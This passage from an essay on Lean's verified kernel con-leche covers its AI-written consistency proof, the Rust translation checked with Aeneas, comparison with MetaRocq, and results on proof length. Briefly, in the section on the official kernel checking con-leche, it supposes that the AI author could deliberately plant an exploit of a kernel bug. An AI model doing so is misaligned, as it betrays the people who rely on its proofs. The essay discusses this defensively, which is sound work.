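As with CANCEL, the theorem is about functions, but the computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from them. That code also depends on Lean's runtime, which manages memory and does arithmetic with large numbers. If the runtime multiplied two large numbers wrongly, con-leche could accept a false equation even though the theorem would still be correct. The faults found in Lean's runtime and in the compiled code for cutting up strings show that such an error is plausible.

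To reduce the risk, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, a language with its own compiler and runtime. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Aeneas turns a Rust program into ordinary mathematical functions (Ho and Protzenko, 2022). Rust's type system tracks which parts of a program may use which data, so the person writing the proof doesn't have to reason about memory. The method does not cover programs that use Rust's "unsafe" code or change data through a shared reference.

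The proof for con-ron is close to the simulation test. It shows that con-leche's algorithm accepts whatever con-ron accepts, so the consistency theorem applies to con-ron too. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect con-leche, and a bug in Rust's could affect con-ron. For both to accept a false proof, the two bugs would have to let through the same mistake, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

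An attacker could search for one bug of each kind, as with the Collatz proof, but would control less. native_decide gives the compiler a new program for each proof, and the attacker may have written that program. Here the two compilers have each compiled one fixed program, and the attacker can change only the input.

Running both con-leche and con-ron does not help if con-leche's theorem is faulty, because con-ron's guarantee depends on it. Aeneas could also model a Rust program incorrectly, and both kernels may run on the same faulty processor. nanoda has no correctness proof, but it was designed separately, so it may catch a mistake that con-leche and con-ron share. This is a good reason for `lake check --paranoid` to run all of them.

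### The official kernel checks its possible replacement

Con-leche was written because of bugs in the official kernel, but that kernel also checked con-leche's proof. If the kernel has another soundness bug, the proof could be invalid and con-leche could be unsound.

The bug would have to affect this particular proof, though. Harrison made the same point about HOL Light in 2006, but he had written that proof himself, so it could have relied on a bug only by accident. Claude wrote this one, so a deliberate exploit is at least conceivable, although Breitner supervised the work closely. An exploit would be particularly harmful because people would use the result to justify trusting other proofs.

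One advantage of con-leche is that it is a single proof, the same for every user, which anyone can recheck with any kernel, including future ones. Someone who later finds a bug in the official kernel could exploit it in a new proof, but couldn't use it to add a flaw to a version of con-leche that is already public. The Lean Kernel Arena has a test named "con-leche", presumably an export of the project. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* records that kiota, a kernel written from scratch in Rust, accepted the test in 2.65 minutes.

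con-leche can check its own proof as well. This is worth doing, since it might reject a step that the official kernel accepted because of a bug. But, as with Milawa's proof of its own fidelity, a faulty checker might wrongly approve itself, so con-leche's approval counts for no more than that of any other kernel.

More kernels for Lean can't detect a contradiction in Lean's logic. If there were one, every statement would have a valid proof, including the statement that con-leche is consistent. The main evidence against a contradiction comes from outside Lean, from set theorists' long experience with inaccessible cardinals and Carneiro's argument on paper that they provide a model of Lean's logic. That argument does not apply directly to Lean 4 because, as Carneiro points out, Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a rule that equates a structure with the tuple of its fields. A proof about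 con-leche in a system with a different foundation, such as HOL4 with a large enough type, would provide the kind of outside check that Milawa has.

Users also have to trust the theorem's statement. If its definition of "accepts" left out part of what the program does, every kernel could correctly approve a proof that didn't cover the program people run. No kernel can detect this, so the few definitions in the statement deserve more human attention than the long proof that Claude wrote.

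### Rocq's verified checker

Rocq had a verified checker years before Lean did. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, formalizes Rocq's type theory in Rocq and includes a checker that its developers proved correct. Carneiro considers it the project most similar to lean4lean.

MetaRocq gets around Gödel's theorem with a different assumption, that every well-typed expression eventually finishes computing. Its developers used this instead of building a model in set theory. If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption about itself. The assumption rules out a proof of False and guarantees that the checker halts when it compares two types by computing them.

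A consistency proof for Lean can't assume that every well-typed expression finishes computing, because Lean's rules allow some that never do. The set-theoretic model doesn't need that assumption. If a checker runs forever on some input, it never accepts that input, so consistency isn't affected.

MetaRocq's result is stronger in one respect, because it also shows that the checker accepts everything the formal rules allow, whereas con-leche's theorem would be true of a checker that accepts nothing. But MetaRocq's proof takes for granted the test that Rocq uses to decide whether a recursive function halts. This gap is significant because several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from its handling of recursive functions.

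### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof about a program stops applying when somebody changes the program, and Lean's developers are currently reworking the kernel's logic. According to de Moura, when Arthur Adjedj submits a change to the official kernel, Breitner reviews it, makes sure con-leche implements the same change, and repairs con-leche's proof.

How much repair a consistency proof needs after a kernel change depends on whether the kernel now accepts less or more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2* (2026) lists a change that makes the kernel reject inductive types that appear in their own definitions with the wrong parameters. If con-leche only added a check like this, it would accept fewer environments, and each of them would still have its model. The proof script might need editing to match the new code, but the proof would need no new mathematics. A change that lets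 the kernel accept something new requires extending the model, and if nobody can find a way to do that, there is reason to doubt the change.

Milawa compared every new checker with Level 1, so the kernel could never accept a theorem that the original rules could not prove. Each version of con-leche is instead compared with set theory. Lean's rules can therefore grow as long as the model still covers them, and a long series of changes does not weaken the system. But Milawa's kernel required a proof before it switched checkers, whereas Lean's developers can release a change to the official kernel before anyone has repaired con-leche's proof. Breitner's review is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on human habit.

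### Is Lean improving its own checker?

Some of what a reasoning system would need to safely extend its own inference already exists. An AI system wrote a checker for Lean in Lean and proved it consistent, and the existing kernel checked the proof. The work took less than three months from Breitner's first experiment to the release, while Carneiro's project has taken years. The new kernel is also faster, measured by instruction count.

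But people made the decisions. Breitner chose the goal, dropped the first design and supervised the second. De Moura's team decided to include con-leche with Lean, and each user decides whether to run it. Lean still uses the official kernel for everyday work, and `lake check` runs the other kernels only on request.

con-leche has also not replaced anything. With `--paranoid`, a careful user accepts a proof only if all the kernels do. Adding another kernel to such a list can never let a false theorem through, even if the new one is full of holes, because it can only add rejections. Nobody needs con-leche's consistency theorem for that. The theorem would become essential if con-leche took over from the official kernel and its approval alone were enough.

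If Lean's developers made that switch, they would do by hand what Milawa's switch command does automatically. Lean would have a checker with stronger evidence that it is correct and fewer places for an AI attacker to look for bugs. The switch would not let Lean prove any new theorems, because con-leche implements Lean's existing logic.

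## Whether shorter proofs amount to more reasoning power

Replacing Lean's official kernel with con-leche would not change which theorems can be proved, and neither would any conservative extension. But computers have limited time and memory, so a theorem is unprovable in practice if its shortest proof is too large to store. We can therefore measure a system's power by which theorems it can prove at all, or by which it can prove with a given amount of time and memory. For example, Milawa's lemma about its evaluator had a proof at every level, but the Level 1 proof did not fit in the computer's memory.

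Davis and Schwartz (1977) combined the two measures in one number. They defined the difficulty of a sentence as the length of the shortest input that makes a verifier accept it, or infinity if no input does. A conservative extension never makes an infinite difficulty finite, but it may greatly reduce a finite one.

A proof's length can be measured in steps or in symbols. Counting symbols better reflects how much a computer has to store and read, since a single step may contain an enormous formula.

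### Short theorems with long proofs

A short theorem of Peano arithmetic may have no short proof, and no computable limit on proof length holds for every theorem. Suppose a program could calculate, for each sentence, a number of symbols that is always enough to prove the sentence if it has a proof. Another program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. No program can decide this for Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate such a limit.

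Harrison shows how to construct one. Take a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. The diagonal lemma gives a fairly short sentence φ that is equivalent to "φ has no proof of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols or fewer". If the system is consistent, then:

1. φ is true. If it were false, it would have a proof within the limit. The system could check that proof and so refute φ, which would make the system inconsistent.
2. φ therefore has no proof within the limit.
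3. φ does have a longer proof. There are only finitely many candidates within the limit, and the system can go through them one by one and confirm that none of them proves φ.

The same system can prove in a few lines that φ is provable. If φ is true, checking the candidate proofs proves it. If φ is false, its wording implies that it has a proof.

Rohit Parikh described sentences of this kind in 1971. Buss writes in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that the gap between the shortest proof of A and the shortest proof of "A is provable" can exceed any function that a program with loops of fixed length can compute.

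The reflection rule, which infers S from "S is provable", closes this gap. It adds no theorems to a 1-consistent system, but it reduces a proof too long for anyone to write to a few pages. Programming outside the kernel cannot do this, because even if an LCF user proved "φ is provable", the kernel would still have to work through more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols to derive φ itself. For such sentences, Davis and Schwartz were right that LCF users cannot add a "really new" rule.

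### New axioms and new rules

Kurt Gödel announced the first theorem about shortening proofs in 1936. It compares Peano arithmetic, which is about numbers, with second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets, and so on. According to the theorem, for any computable function g, however fast it grows, infinitely many theorems of each system can be proved in some number of steps k in the next system up, but not in g(k) steps or fewer in their own. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, quotes Gödel's remark that moving up an order shortens infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount".

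Gödel never published a proof of his theorem on the lengths of proofs. The theorem is hard to prove because it measures length in steps. A ten-step proof can contain formulas of any length, so no program can simply go through all the ten-step proofs. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) recounts that Andrzej Mostowski, and later Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, proved a version that counts symbols instead. Parikh and Jan Krajíček proved Gödel's version, but only for restricted notations.

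Parikh's argument for the lowest case uses the statements "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in n steps or fewer". Second-order arithmetic can prove each of these in the same number of steps, by proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent and then substituting n. Parikh showed that if Peano arithmetic could also prove them all in some fixed number of steps, it could prove the general statement and therefore its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent.

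Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's speed-up claim for arithmetic of every order in its usual notation. The result holds even if every tautology counts as an axiom, so skipping propositional steps does not explain the shorter proofs. Buss also gave a second proof that avoids self-referential sentences.

If one counts symbols, almost any new axiom has a similar effect. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's short argument. Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let A be a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute. Suppose some computable function limited how much the axiom A could shorten proofs of T's existing theorems. Then a program could decide whether any sentence S follows from T together with "not A":

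1. S follows from T and "not A" exactly when T proves "A or S".
2. With A as an axiom, "A or S" has a very short proof.
3. So if T proves "A or S" at all, it has a proof within a limit that the program can compute. The program checks every proof up to that limit.

No program can decide this question, so there is no such function.

By contrast, there is always a computable limit on how much a conservative extension can shorten proofs. If the extended system proves a sentence in the old language, the old system proves it too, so a program that searches through the old system's proofs will eventually find one. The extended system has only finitely many n-symbol proofs of such sentences, so the program can run this search for each of them, and the length of the longest proof it finds is the limit for n.

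The difference in proof length can still be enormous. Gödel–Bernays set theory extends ZFC with classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets, but it proves nothing new about sets. Pudlak compares the two on the statement "ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in N symbols or fewer", where N is a tower of n twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). The length of the Gödel–Bernays proof grows like a fixed power of n, while the length of the ZFC proof is at least a fixed power of N. When n is 5, N already has 19,729 digits.

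The reflection rule can shorten proofs by more than this. Pudlak's results imply that the limit on this shortening is computable but outgrows every function that the old system can prove has a value for every input. This fits the earlier finding that the old system cannot prove the rule safe, since such a proof would show that the search for a proof in the old system always succeeds.

Other conservative extensions shorten proofs very little. Ramsey's theorem for pairs says that if every pair of whole numbers is coloured red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. *Ramsey’s theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (2023) finds that, for a broad class of sentences, adding this theorem as an axiom to one weak theory shortens proofs only polynomially. Over a still weaker theory, it shortens some proofs by more than any fixed number of exponentials. How much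 an extension shortens proofs therefore depends heavily on how strong the original system was.

### Boolos's curious inference

Many of these examples are statements about proofs. In 1987 the American logician George Boolos published one that isn't. It concerns a starting object 1, an operation s ("the next one"), a function f and a property D. There are five premises, which hold for all n and x:

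1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(sx).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for ssss1.

If the objects are the positive whole numbers, the first three premises determine f. Then f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. The values of f(4, x) begin 2, 4 and 65,536, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. That number is also f(5, 3), so f(5, 5) is vastly larger.

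The obvious proof derives D(1), D(2), D(3) and so on until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos estimated that in a standard system of first-order logic, which can generalise about objects but not about sets of objects, every proof has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Second-order logic allows a much shorter argument:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains sx. Let N be the set of objects that belong to every inductive set. Ketland describes this as the main definition the proof needs.
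2. N is itself inductive. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D.
3. f(1, x) is in N for every x in N. This holds for x = 1 by premise 1, and premise 2 carries it from x to sx.
4. Suppose f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then the same is true of f(sn, x). It holds for x = 1 by premise 1. If f(sn, x) is in N, premise 3 says that f(sn, sx) is f applied to n and a member of N, so it is in N too.
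5. From lines 3 and 4, f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5), and by line 2 it has property D.

The argument never calculates f(5, 5). The formal proof, written out without abbreviations, fills less than a page. Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, divided it into fourteen lemmas, which Isabelle verified quickly. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) had Isabelle's automatic tools prove the inference after people supplied only one or two definitions.

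Whenever second-order logic derives a first-order conclusion from first-order premises, a first-order proof also exists, so the two logics are equally powerful here by the first measure. They differ by the second measure because no computer could ever hold the first-order proof in this case. A user with only a first-order checker and a theory of arithmetic could still establish the conclusion by proving that the long proof exists, then applying the reflection rule.

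Ketland gives more familiar examples. If 100 people in a room live in 99 houses, at least two share a house. Without numbers or sets, a first-order proof of this would probably need more than 10⁸ symbols. Just stating that a library has at least a million books would take about 10⁷ symbols, or 10 kilometres of print. Ketland uses these examples against philosophers who deny that numbers and sets exist. The examples matter less for the design of provers, because HOL, Lean and Rocq can all express statements about numbers and sets from the start.

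### Do important theorems need new rules?

Davis and Schwartz knew that new axioms could shorten some proofs enormously, but thought the sentences involved always had "an artificial post-hoc flavor". They predicted that new rules would make important theorems in ordinary mathematics much easier to prove, and expected that no fixed system could match this gain. They argued that ZFC could express almost all of mathematics in principle, but that writing real proofs in its raw formal language was "quite unfeasible".

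Pudlak's survey supports their evidence from "cut-free" systems, since removing the lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of iterated exponentials. But the survey also supports Harrison's reply that this is irrelevant to real provers. Proofs can be translated between the usual systems that allow lemmas with only polynomial growth, so if a prover already has lemmas, switching from one standard set of logical rules to another brings no comparable gain.

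Buss describes a version of Peano arithmetic that illustrates Harrison's complaint that counting steps ignores the work each step takes. Its axioms are all the sentences "A and k = k", where k is the code number of an ordinary proof of A. Every theorem A then has a proof with the same small number of steps, but the proofs are no easier to check, because anyone checking the axiom has to decode k and check the proof inside it. *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo* translates proofs in higher-order arithmetic into first-order proofs that are longer only by a constant factor, by letting a program do some of the work between steps. The apparent size of Gödel's speed-up therefore depends on what counts as a step. Harrison's objection does not apply to Boolos's inference, where the number of symbols is itself impossibly large.

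Harrison's third point was that nobody had found a natural theorem that needed this kind of help. He cited experience with HOL and Mizar, and Gerhard Gentzen's 1935 remark that mathematics uses "only very few easily classifiable and constantly recurring forms of inference". If an exception turned up, adding a single axiom for it might be reasonable. *Metatheory and reflection* adds that any extended system has infeasible theorems of its own, and that a natural example might well be one of them.

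Harrison admitted that having no examples proves nothing, and later work on proof length shows why. In 1998 Pudlak wrote that researchers could show that a statement needs long proofs only if the statement was artificial or the proof system was very weak. Much the same is true in 2026, even for propositional logic. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) discusses Frege systems, which are ordinary textbook systems for propositional logic. These systems are still only conjectured to have no short proofs that certain computations require large circuits. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) shows that some formulas are hard to prove, but in a system that allows only two layers of connectives. If a famous conjecture had a proof in HOL but no feasible one, nobody would know how to show this, and the conjecture would look like any other open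 problem.

Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, come closer to a natural example. Presburger arithmetic has addition but no general multiplication. One set of axioms for it includes induction, and another replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime number, such as "every number is 0, 1 or 2 more than a multiple of 3". Both prove the same theorems. Daoud and Pakhomov consider the statement that one can divide every number, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ. With induction, the length of the proof grows polynomially with n. Without it, the proof for n = 10 must use the axiom for some prime above 2⁵¹², and that axiom alone has more than 10¹⁵⁴ symbols.

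This statement is about ordinary division and doesn't refer to proofs. But Harrison could object that nobody would build an arithmetic prover without induction, just as nobody would build one without lemmas.

### Finding proofs and checking very large ones

A computing limit has to cover finding a proof as well as checking it, and shorter proofs make the search much smaller. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs of 100 steps but only 10¹⁰ of ten steps. This is a strong argument for using larger inference steps in the search, but not for adding them to the kernel. A search program can treat a derived rule as one step, and the kernel can check the expanded proof afterwards. The kernel needs the new rule only when the expanded proof is too long to check.

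In a letter to John von Neumann in 1956, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He thought the time might grow only in proportion to n or n². If so, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Buss points out that this would mean P = NP, which is still an open question. If Gödel's guess were right, proof length would be nearly all that mattered, because finding a short proof would take little more work than reading it.

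The huge Lean proofs of 2026 partly support Harrison, because they show that a computer can check a formal proof of even Fermat's Last Theorem. At the speed de Moura reports for con-leche (2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds), checking a billion-line library, the size people have proposed, would take about 11 hours. Memory and file formats are more pressing problems than time, and solving them doesn't require new rules of inference.

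This is limited evidence for two reasons. First, a list of completed formal proofs can include only theorems with feasible proofs. Second, Lean's proofs are not fully expansive in the sense Harrison defended, because Lean's kernel runs programs and has built-in arithmetic.

Harrison's main defence of primitive inference was that it is usually slower by only a constant factor. This is a good answer to the claim that some theorems are out of reach in principle, but constants matter when computing time is limited. A factor of 40, which Harrison measured for decision diagrams, would turn 11 hours into about 18 days. The factor of 3,000 from the Kepler project would turn 11 hours into nearly four years. For theorems that depend on heavy calculation, a faster kernel rule can therefore determine whether anybody completes the proof, as Gonthier believed it had for the four colour theorem. For most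 other mathematics, nobody has yet shown that a new rule achieves more than good lemmas, derived rules and a faster computer can.
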